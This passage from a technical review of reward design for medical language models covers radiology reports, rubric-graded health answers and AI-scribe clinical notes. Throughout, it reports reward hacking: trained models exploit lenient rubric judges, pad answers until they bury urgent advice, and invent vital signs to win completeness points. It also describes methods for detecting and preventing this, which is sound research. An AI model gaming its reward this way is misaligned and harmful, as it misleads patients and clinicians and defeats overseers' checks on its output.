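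In comparisons on one of the four collections, the combined reward improved the metrics more evenly than any single-metric reward, and it gave the best RadCliQ score. The number of errors per report fell steadily during training when the reward included the error count, but fluctuated when it didn't. In the final evaluation, 14.8% of UniRG-CXR's reports had at least four errors, compared with 32.3% for MedVersa, an earlier system. CheXprompt counted the errors for both the reward and this evaluation, so part of the difference may come from training on its judgments.

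The team tested in several ways whether the gains extended beyond the training setup:

- RaTEScore, which matches medical entities but allows for synonyms, also improved, although it was not part of the reward.
- A version trained without two of the data sources outperformed earlier systems on both. One was IU X-ray, a public collection, and the other was a private set of 11,815 studies from across the United States.
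- Performance was similar across groups defined by sex, age and race, and in every group it exceeded that of the next-best system.
- When the model could read the patient's previous report, it clearly outperformed a baseline that simply copied that report, including in cases where the disease had changed.

The results on unseen hospitals make it unlikely that the model had only learned the reporting style of its training data. They are weaker evidence against exploitation of the metrics, because a metric's biases apply at every hospital. The RaTEScore results add a little evidence, but RaTEScore, like RadGraph F1, compares medical entities with a reference report, so it may reward some of the same habits. The published comparisons on unseen hospitals are with other systems, so they don't show how much of the advantage came from reinforcement learning and how much from the larger and more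 varied training data.

*EditGRPO* makes that comparison on a smaller scale. Zhang and colleagues trained models with and without reinforcement learning on one hospital's reports, then tested them on two other collections. Reinforcement learning raised the average over their metrics from 0.403 to 0.435 on IU X-ray and from 0.174 to 0.260 on PadChest-GR, a Spanish collection. Most of the metrics in that average were also in the reward or closely related to it. The test therefore shows that the higher scores carried over to new patients, but only GREEN separately checks whether the reports were more accurate.

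## Medical answers graded against rubrics

Researchers can score a generated radiology report against the one a radiologist wrote, but a patient's question about neck pain has no single reference answer, and a good reply has to do several things. Developers therefore often have an LLM judge grade such replies against a rubric, marking each criterion as met or not met.

Rubrics began mainly as a way to evaluate models. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics for training instead. They had a language model use reference answers to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical prompts, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO. On HealthBench, their best version scored up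 to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's direct rating from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and graded the test, so part of that gain could reflect its biases. Those biases are less likely to explain a relative gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

### How criteria become a reward

The usual reward is a weighted share of the criteria:

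$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so an answer earns the points for those criteria by avoiding the faults.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) gives three criteria from a HealthBench rubric for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. The table applies them to two invented answers.

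| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives direct instructions for relieving neck strain and improving posture | +9 | Holds | Holds |
| Suggests texting less and calling more | +6 | Does not hold | Holds |
| Fails to advise seeking professional help if symptoms such as numbness or tingling appear | −5 | Does not hold | Holds |
| Reward | | 14/20 = 0.70 | 15/20 = 0.75 |

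Answer B scores higher although it leaves out the safety advice, because a tip about phone calls is worth one point more. HealthBench's own formula, which subtracts points for faults and divides by the positive weights only, gives the same order (0.60 for A and 0.67 for B). The full rubric has more criteria, but any summed score has this weakness, because points for meeting one criterion can make up for missing another.

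Gunjal and colleagues call this method *explicit aggregation*. In the alternative, *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one overall score. Their best results came from implicit aggregation.

### Training with a weak judge or a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the increase in rubric reward remains when better judges grade the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and much more expensive to run. The other training settings were identical.

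Three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the trained models' answers against the same rubrics. This panel's scores were never used as reward. The training judge and the panel scored the same answers with the same criteria and weights, so any gap between their scores comes from the judging. The judges' errors here were not planted, unlike the biases Wang and colleagues added to their judge.

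The researchers measured these errors with an *exploitation rate*. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check, and computed

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one weighted 5, the rate is 50%. A criterion that only two panel models reject doesn't count, so the rate is a conservative estimate.

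| Training judge and domain | Agreement with panel before training | Verdicts that wrongly gave credit | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

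The initial 39% is probably mostly ordinary error. Before training, the panel credited the medical answers with only about a quarter of the rubric weight, so a judge that wrongly gives credit in 10% of its verdicts is wrong about more than a third of what it credits. The rise to 65% is the evidence that training made the problem worse. By the end, according to the panel, about two-thirds of what the policy had newly appeared to satisfy was absent from its answers.

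The exploitation rate is a share, so it can also rise because real improvements run out while false credits continue at the same pace. This appears to have happened too. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and had fallen to 0.360 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with the exploitation rate starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points.

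The figures for the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, are harder to interpret because it agreed with medical experts about as well as the panel did on a separate set of answers the experts had marked. Its macro F1 was 80.2, compared with 80.5 for the panel's unanimous rejections and 76.3 for GPT-4o-mini. When the panel and GPT-OSS-120B disagree, the panel isn't clearly right, so some of the remaining 15% to 21% may be legitimate differences of opinion.

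HealthBench provides a check with different rubrics, written by physicians, and a different judge, GPT-4.1. On 1,000 of its conversations, the untrained model scored 0.214. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues write that the weak-judge model lost 25% of its gain after the peak, but their table of scores implies about 19%. By either figure, the model kept most of its gain.

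### Three kinds of grading error

To find out how the judges went wrong, the researchers collected all 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave new credit that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 summarised the reason for each error in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into categories. The criteria in the table are slightly shortened sample items from the study's rubrics, and the answers are invented.

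| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that a judge might wrongly credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crediting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Lists at least three symptoms of a disease | Lists two |
| Treating something implied as if it were stated | 34.6% | Advises consulting a healthcare provider before taking any action | Mentions which drugs doctors usually prescribe |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | States that pregnancy affects the blood |

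The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect fundamental limits of checking rubrics, rather than weaknesses of a particular model. The same two models described and sorted all the cases, which could also make the proportions look more alike than they are.

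All three errors let a policy earn credit for touching on the required content without supplying it, and a longer answer touches on more criteria. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls a similar problem "vacuous credit", in which judges give high scores on criteria even though the required information or action is missing. Adding explicit checks for that content, along with rubrics that adapt during training, improved results on several medical tasks.

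### A warning sign in the model's own probabilities

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also developed a measure that needs no outside judge, the *self-internalization gap*. It measures how closely the answers that the policy writes on its own resemble those it writes when it can see the rubric:

1. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
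2. They compute the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to each answer when it can see the rubric.
3. They compute the same average for the same answer when the policy sees only the user's question.
4. They subtract the figure from step 2 from the figure in step 3 and average the result over all the answers.

The result is normally negative, because the policy assigns these answers a higher probability when it is given the rubric. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, a gap of −0.4. If training raises the figure without the rubric to −1.0 and leaves the other unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.2, so the policy has become more likely to write such answers without the rubric.

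This works because answers written with the rubric in view score well on it. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the model could see the criteria, while the policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without seeing them. The score with the rubric also stayed high throughout training, so a shrinking gap meant that the policy was approaching a good target.

Within each of the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two series that both rise early in training will correlate strongly almost regardless of the cause, so the timing of the peaks is more informative. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judges' scores peaked at or near the end of training, after the panel's had started to fall. Longer answers don't explain the gap either. Answers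 grew more with the weak judges (4.1-fold in medicine, compared with 2.8-fold with the strong judge), yet those were the runs where the gap stopped closing.

The gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it measures progress towards answers that follow the rubric. If those answers are long-winded or contain errors that no criterion covers, the gap can shrink while the model's answers get worse.

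### A rubric that leaves things out

Mahmoud and colleagues found this kind of fault in the medical run with the strong judge. They compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows the average ratings on the RubricHub prompts and on HealthBench.

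| Quality | RubricHub, before → after | HealthBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

Even judges who couldn't see the rubric found the answers more complete after training, by 1.07 points on the RubricHub prompts. But factual correctness fell by 0.85, and the judges considered the answers worse overall. If the goal is a good medical answer, this is reward hacking, even if the judge applying the rubric reads every criterion correctly.

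The content of the rubrics offers an explanation. The researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Those that reward including a fact, disclaimer, style feature or other content carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the satisfaction rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for criteria that reward inclusion and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for those that penalise errors or unwanted content. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. HealthBench's criteria are less one-sided (76.1% and 22.5%), and the overall rating fell much less there.

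Meanwhile, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, those that met more of the "include something" criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong was not correlated with meeting these criteria (−0.01), so the answers seem to contain more errors mainly because they contain more claims. The judges score factual correctness by the number of errors, so a longer answer with the same error rate gets a lower mark. The number of errors also matters to a patient who might act on any of the claims.

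Mahmoud and colleagues list three main limits to their findings. They ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs. Their reference is a panel of language models, which may make some of the same errors as the training judges. They also found only a correlation between one-sided rubrics and worse answers, and suggest testing whether the rubrics are the cause by changing the weights or adding criteria for unwanted content.

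### Charging for false and unnecessary content

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, ran such tests on the same policy and medical prompts, with a different training judge. They describe the standard reward as measuring only recall, the share of the desired content that an answer covers. Their own reward adds precision. A language model splits the answer into sentence-like units and decides whether each one is factually correct and whether it contributes enough to the rubric to be necessary. If several units address the same criterion, they share the credit for it, so repetition lowers precision. The reward combines precision P and recall R in the same way as the F1 scores for radiology reports:

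$$F_\beta = \frac{(1 + \beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally, and a larger β gives more weight to recall. GPT-5.4, which was not used to compute the reward, evaluated the results.

| Reward | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Preferred to untrained model (%) | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric reward | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
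| More weight on criteria for unwanted content | 36.4 | 24.2 | 8.5 | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added (necessary, correct) | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 |
| Overall preference, no rubric score | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 |
| Recall and precision (β = 1) | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

Changing the weights or adding two general criteria barely helped. The judge scores a general criterion once for the whole answer, so after an answer fails it, more padding brings no further penalty. The precision term penalizes every unnecessary or false unit. Compared with the standard reward, it lowered recall by 3.2 points and more than doubled precision. This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the missing penalty causes much of the damage, although a reward based on a judge's choice of the better answer overall did nearly as well on preference.

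The preference figures depend heavily on the instructions to the judge. Using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, Ryu and colleagues told the judge to count false claims and to rank a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. The judge then preferred one of Ryu and colleagues' less successful variants to the untrained model in 20.7% of comparisons, but in 88.6% when given instructions from another study. Ryu and colleagues didn't report results for the standard reward under the second set of instructions. The decline in factual correctness and the growth in length are firmer findings because they don't depend on the judge's overall verdict.

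*ConRub-Med* (2026) also subtracted credit when an answer addressed a criterion incorrectly. With this grading, the average on medical tests was 51.51, compared with 49.26 when criteria were marked only as met or unmet, and the answers were shorter. The training reward was lower (about 0.75 compared with 0.78 to 0.80), partly because deductions tend to lower the score for the same answer, so the two rewards aren't directly comparable.

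### Higher coverage and less appropriate answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger drop in quality and attributes it to how the reward combines the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on RubricHub's medical prompts, with three training runs for each main method. The model Doubao-mini supplied the reward, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the evaluation.

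*Coverage* is the HealthBench score on the criteria specific to each conversation. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of its criteria, agreed on by physicians, for whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating clearly that someone needs emergency care. For the smaller model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

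One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which is not to bury an emergency referral in a verbose answer. Across all prompts, the average answer grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an imperfect substitute for a physician. Its agreement with physicians' labels, measured by balanced F1, was 0.62, close to the 0.65 between physicians. On complex responses, its agreement was 0.45, compared with 0.57 between physicians. A judge from the training judge's family also found that appropriateness fell, but by 8 points instead of 28, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

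The researchers also had two judges compare pairs of answers without a rubric or any indication of which model wrote them. The table gives the share of decided pairs in which each judge preferred the untrained model.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The title's claim holds best for medicine, where both judges preferred the untrained model. In science, they reached opposite conclusions about the same answers, apparently because DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the extra length and GPT-5.6-luna did not.

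Accuracy changed little on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions graded with an answer key instead of a rubric. It fell from 65.2% to 62.6% for the smaller model and from 69.0% to 68.9% for the larger one. A team that looked only at coverage would have concluded that the models had made medical progress, which the exam results don't support.

### Why a sum favours the easy criteria

Under a weighted sum, the expected reward is

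$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where pᵢ is the probability that the policy's answer meets criterion i. Raising pᵢ by a given amount always earns wᵢ / Σw times that amount, however hard the criterion is. With equal weights, recognising an emergency is worth the same as a reminder to drink water, and the reminder is far easier to produce. A policy trained on the sum will therefore tend to collect the easy criteria first.

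The researchers tested this incentive without any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a specific checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending a needless, risky test changed the reward by 0.3 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase. If these effects are additive, an answer that drops its key advice and names one extra item gains about 6 points.

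Their remedy, *protocol-level rubrics*, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that correspond to stages of care, such as ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets all of the group's criteria. Each group also has a failure clause naming a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains.

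Suppose three criteria form one group, and the policy meets them independently with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy earns the group's points with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Raising the hard criterion's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 adds another 0.081, while raising an easy one's from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.009. If the criteria were scored separately and summed with equal weights, both changes would add the same amount.

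The scores depend heavily on which criteria are grouped together. In the neck-pain example, putting the posture instructions and the safety advice in one group and the tip about calling in another gives answer A 0.70 and answer B 0.30. Grouping the posture instructions with the tip about calling instead gives answer A 0.25 and answer B 0.75, so answer B, which lacks the safety advice, wins by a wider margin than before. Because points still add up across groups, meeting a group of minor criteria can make up for missing an important one in another group.

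### How much the grouping repaired

The table compares ways of combining the same criteria with changes that keep the sum, all for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
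| Groups, with the original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubrics | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Protocol-level rubrics recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness (38%), and coverage also rose. The larger model recovered about half of its loss. Grouping the criteria without rewriting them produced most of the gain, so how the scores are combined matters. But Gunjal and colleagues' implicit aggregation, in which the judge gives one overall score, did just as well without groups or failure clauses.

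Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. A strong penalty for moving away from the untrained model brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but mainly by preventing the policy from learning much, and coverage reached only 28.4.

Even with protocol-level rubrics, answers averaged 9,800 characters and appropriateness stayed 17 points below the untrained model's. In blind comparisons between the repaired policy and the untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the repaired policy in about two-thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 80%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had also written the grouped rubrics, which might have biased the results in their favour, but appropriateness changed by less than two points when another model wrote them.

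The researchers present their results as an alternative to Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics omit important faults, but their data support both explanations. Adding a single criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 even with the ordinary sum. Combining this criterion with protocol-level rubrics raised appropriateness to 43.1. The gain from the single criterion was much larger than Ryu and colleagues got from adding general criteria, perhaps because it carried as much weight as a whole group, between a sixth and a third of the total.

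A model trained to imitate high-scoring example answers, without reinforcement learning, scored 66.3 on appropriateness, higher than models trained with any of these rewards. Its HealthBench coverage was about the same as that of the model trained with protocol-level rubrics. However, it lost 5.7 points on MedQA, while the protocol-level model stayed level with the untrained one. The imitation result suggests that rubrics can be useful for choosing good examples even when using their sum as the reward does harm.

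### Longer answers and HealthBench scores

*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) provides separate evidence on how to combine criteria, from a 31-billion-parameter medical model. Its developers compared the two kinds of aggregation on HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset, and HealthBench Professional, which uses requests from clinicians. They also adjusted each score for length:

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

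Here s is the score from 0 to 1, ℓ is the answer's length in characters, and c is 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard and 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional. Each additional 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 lowers the score by 7.8 points out of 100 on HealthBench Hard and 2.9 on HealthBench Professional.

| Test | Aggregation | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | Sum of criteria | 56.19 | 3.82 |
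| HealthBench Hard | One overall score | 50.50 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional | Sum of criteria | 68.30 | 44.57 |
| HealthBench Professional | One overall score | 64.07 | 53.45 |

Training on the sum gave higher unadjusted scores on both benchmarks but lower adjusted ones. The drop to 3.82 is due in large part to the steep penalty on HealthBench Hard, but the sum also falls behind under the milder penalty. With the sum, answers grew to about twice the length of those trained on one overall score. The developers suggest that a judge giving an overall score stops raising it once the answer is good enough, whereas a sum keeps rising with each additional criterion met. They chose the overall score for their model.

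This choice didn't remove the effect of length. The finished model, in the version that answers without a reasoning trace, scored 41.87 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 22.95 for the model it started from. After adjustment for length, the scores were 25.25 and 18.50, so the gain shrank from 18.9 points to 6.8.

The version that reasons before answering gained an unadjusted 27.7 points on HealthBench Hard, while its accuracy on four multiple-choice medical tests changed by at most 0.26 points. But the developers had also trained the model on exam questions, partly to preserve its accuracy on exams, so the flat result doesn't isolate the effect of the rubrics. The two kinds of test also measure different skills. The version without reasoning gained most in context awareness, which rose from 8.95 to 36.22, while accuracy as HealthBench measures it rose from 34.90 to 43.98. Exam questions supply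 the facts needed to answer them, so they can't show whether a model has become better at noticing that a patient left something out.

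## Clinical notes and counselling replies

A scorer can compare a clinical note with the conversation it summarises, which isn't possible for most answers to patients' questions. If the reward doesn't depend on that comparison, training can teach a model to invent findings.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, studied this problem with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the scribe. It read transcripts of doctor-patient visits from the ACI-Bench collection and wrote a note on each. An 8-billion-parameter model, the auditor, scored nine elements of each note, such as the history of the illness, the vital signs and the treatment plan. Each element received 0 if absent, 1 if partly documented and 2 if fully documented, and the reward was the total divided by 18.

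GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger model used as the reference, rated each note's quality from 0 to 1 and counted factual errors, unsupported claims and invented numeric vital signs. The researchers call a note a severe fabrication if it contains at least three invented numbers. No physicians reviewed the notes, so the quality ratings may not match doctors' ratings. The count of invented numbers is more reliable, because it mainly requires checking whether each number appears in the transcript.

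### Why a completeness score rewards invented vital signs

In one visit, the doctor says only that the patient's vital signs look "completely normal", but the note lists a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72, a respiratory rate of 16, a temperature of 98.6°F and an oxygen saturation of 98%. The auditor gave this note 18 out of 18, but the reference rated its quality at 0.5 and counted six invented values (blood pressure counts as two) and 12 unsupported claims.

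The auditor could see the transcript, but its instructions were to check only whether the note documented each element. When a transcript contains no measurements, an accurate note can therefore score 0 or 1 for vital signs, while a note with invented ones scores 2. There is the same incentive to invent examination findings and test results. Medical-answer rubrics that mostly reward inclusion have a similar weakness.

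The researchers trained the scribe with direct preference optimization, the pair-based method that Tamo and colleagues also used. The auditor ranked 16 of the scribe's notes on each transcript, and the researchers paired the best with the worst and the second best with the second worst. A note was preferred if its reward was more than 0.01 higher than the other's. A single point for vital signs is worth 0.056, so it could decide a pair.

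In a run with the original auditor, 15 of 64 notes (23%) were severe fabrications, up from 1.6% before training, and the quality rating fell from 0.651 to 0.528. In an experiment with older models and a larger auditor (72 billion parameters), severe fabrications rose from 0.81% to 22.12% of notes, and the average score from a different reference model fell from 12.36 to 10.25 out of 18. The larger auditor had the same instructions and didn't prevent the problem, which suggests that the instructions were the main cause.

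Hospitals also encounter invented measurements. Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, surveyed clinicians after a 16-week trial of an AI scribe in Australia. Of the 43 who responded, 47% had seen hallucinations, including weights and blood pressures that nobody had discussed. This figure does not measure how many notes contained errors. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues checked 12,999 sentences from generated notes and found hallucinations in 1.47%. Neither figure shows whether training on a completeness score contributed to the errors.

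### Choosing which notes to check

A team could have experts check some notes and revise the auditor's instructions wherever the auditor disagrees with the experts, but a check done before training can miss errors that training later makes common. For example, the scribe rarely invents vital signs before training. If 1.6% of its notes at that stage are severe fabrications, a random sample of eight has an 88% chance of containing none.

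Dandapanthula and colleagues propose *envelope sampling*, which looks for notes that training could make common:

1. Train a copy of the scribe against the original auditor.
2. For each possible note, calculate the highest probability that a trained scribe could give it if the auditor's scores were wrong by up to a chosen amount. These values form the envelope.
3. Sample notes in proportion to the envelope and have an expert label them.
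4. Revise the auditor to correct the disagreements.
5. Train the original scribe against the revised auditor.

The value for a note x is

$$\text{envelope}(x) = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,e^{-\beta\sigma}}, \qquad \sigma = \min\left(\frac{M}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}},\ S\right)$$

Here, s is the probability that the copy from step 1 assigns to the note, and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. σ is the largest error the method allows for in the auditor's score of that note, relative to its scores of the others. M limits the typical size of the errors, and S limits the largest error.

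Suppose the scribe can write only three notes, and βσ is 3 for each, so that e^(−βσ) is about 0.05.

| Note | Probability before training | Probability after training against the auditor (s) | Envelope | Sampling probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.980 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Invents vital signs | 0.015 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| Invents examination findings | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

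For the third note, the envelope is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.92 × 0.05), or 0.63. Dividing this by the column's total of 2.49 gives a sampling probability of 0.25, so an expert would see the invented examination in about one sample in four, compared with one in 200 from the original scribe and one in 12 or 13 from the trained copy.

The researchers prove an upper limit on how much worse a policy trained on the revised auditor can be than one trained on the true reward. The limit grows with the revised auditor's remaining error on the sampled notes and with a coverage factor, which is large when training favours notes that the sampling rarely produces. Envelope sampling minimises the worst case of this factor. The proof assumes that the true reward and the revised auditor are both close to the original auditor, which the researchers acknowledge typically can't be verified.

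Calculating the envelope for every possible note is impossible, so the researchers drew notes from the trained copy and randomly rejected some, giving more probable notes a higher chance of rejection. They aimed to keep 80%.

### Results with a revised auditor

GPT-5.6 Sol revised the auditor's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, which came either from the original scribe or from envelope sampling. The table averages three runs. The original auditor scored completeness in every column, so those scores are comparable.

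| Measure | Before training | 128 updates, auditor revised with ordinary samples | 128 updates, auditor revised with envelope samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, original auditor (0–1) | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |
| Quality, reference model (0–1) | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Severe fabrications (%) | 1.6 | 19.8 | 1.0 |

With ordinary samples, the notes looked more complete to the original auditor, but about one in five was a severe fabrication. This is reward hacking if the goal is an accurate note. With envelope samples, completeness rose by about half as much, and the other two measures stayed close to their starting values. The revision therefore prevented the damage but did little to improve the notes.

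The revised instructions help explain the difference. In one run, the version based on ordinary samples capped an element's score at 1 if the element contained a material unsupported claim, but gave 0 to an element missing from the note. A scribe with no measurements to report could therefore gain a point by inventing some. The version based on envelope samples gave 0 to any invented set of numeric vital signs and stated that leaving out information absent from the transcript was not a defect.

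The size of the benefit is uncertain. After 32 updates, the two methods performed equally well. When the researchers repeated the training with two other random seeds, using the labelled notes and instructions from one run, 10 of 128 notes were severe fabrications with envelope sampling and 15 of 128 with ordinary sampling.

Taking notes directly from the trained copy, without the envelope's reweighting, worked at least as well as envelope sampling. After 64 updates, it produced 1 severe fabrication in 192 notes, compared with 4 for envelope sampling and 29 for ordinary sampling. Its notes also had fewer unsupported claims (3.56 per note compared with 4.62). The two successful methods had selected 17 of the same 24 notes. For this task, most of the benefit seems to come from checking what a model writes after training against the auditor.

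The reweighting matters more when the judge overrates some errors much more than others. In a simulation with four bad outputs, the judge overrated one so strongly that the trained copy produced almost nothing else. Checking the copy's outputs corrected that error but missed the other three, while envelope sampling found all four.

The researchers also tested the method on trivia questions, with a judge that rewarded agreement with a user's wrong answer. Before optimisation, the model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimising for the judge's score raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 ordinary samples lowered the error rate only to 33.5%. The same number of samples from the optimised model lowered it to 4.8%, and envelope samples lowered it to 2.1%.

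### Checking each claim against the conversation

A reward can also penalise invented claims from the start. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and DocLens, an evaluation tool that uses GPT-4o to break the conversation and the note into short factual claims. Recall is the share of the conversation's claims that the note supports, and precision is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports. The reward is 10 times their F1 score.

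Suppose a conversation contains 20 claims and a note correctly states 14 of them and nothing else. Precision is 1, recall is 0.7 and F1 is 0.82. Adding six invented vital signs lowers precision to 0.7 and leaves recall unchanged, so F1 falls to 0.70. The original auditor in the previous experiment could have given the note a higher score for the same addition.

The researchers trained on 800 conversations and tested on 200 others, as well as on ACI-Bench, which they hadn't used in training.

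| Test | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out conversations | Precision | 0.844 | 0.899 |
| | Recall | 0.646 | 0.692 |
| | F1 | 0.732 | 0.782 |
| ACI-Bench | Precision | 0.886 | 0.908 |
| | Recall | 0.652 | 0.697 |
| | F1 | 0.753 | 0.788 |

A variant that gave no reward to notes with an F1 below 0.6 reached similar scores in two passes through the data instead of three.

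DocLens scores were both the training reward and the source of these results. As a separate check, GPT-5 compared the ACI-Bench notes. It preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and brevity, and found fewer omissions and hallucinations in them. For factuality, it preferred the two models' notes almost equally often, although the paper's abstract lists factuality among the improvements. The comparison wasn't blind, because the prompt labelled each note as coming from the base model or the GRPO model. The evidence that the notes became more complete is stronger than the evidence that they became more accurate. On ACI-Bench, precision was already 0.886 before training and rose by only 0.022, a difference that pairwise preferences could easily miss.

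An F1 reward doesn't remove every incentive to guess. If each supported claim matches one claim from the conversation, adding a claim raises the expected F1 when its chance of being right is more than about half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.78, that threshold is about 39%. An invented blood pressure is far less likely than that to be right, but a doubtful reading of an ambiguous remark may be likely enough to raise the expected score.

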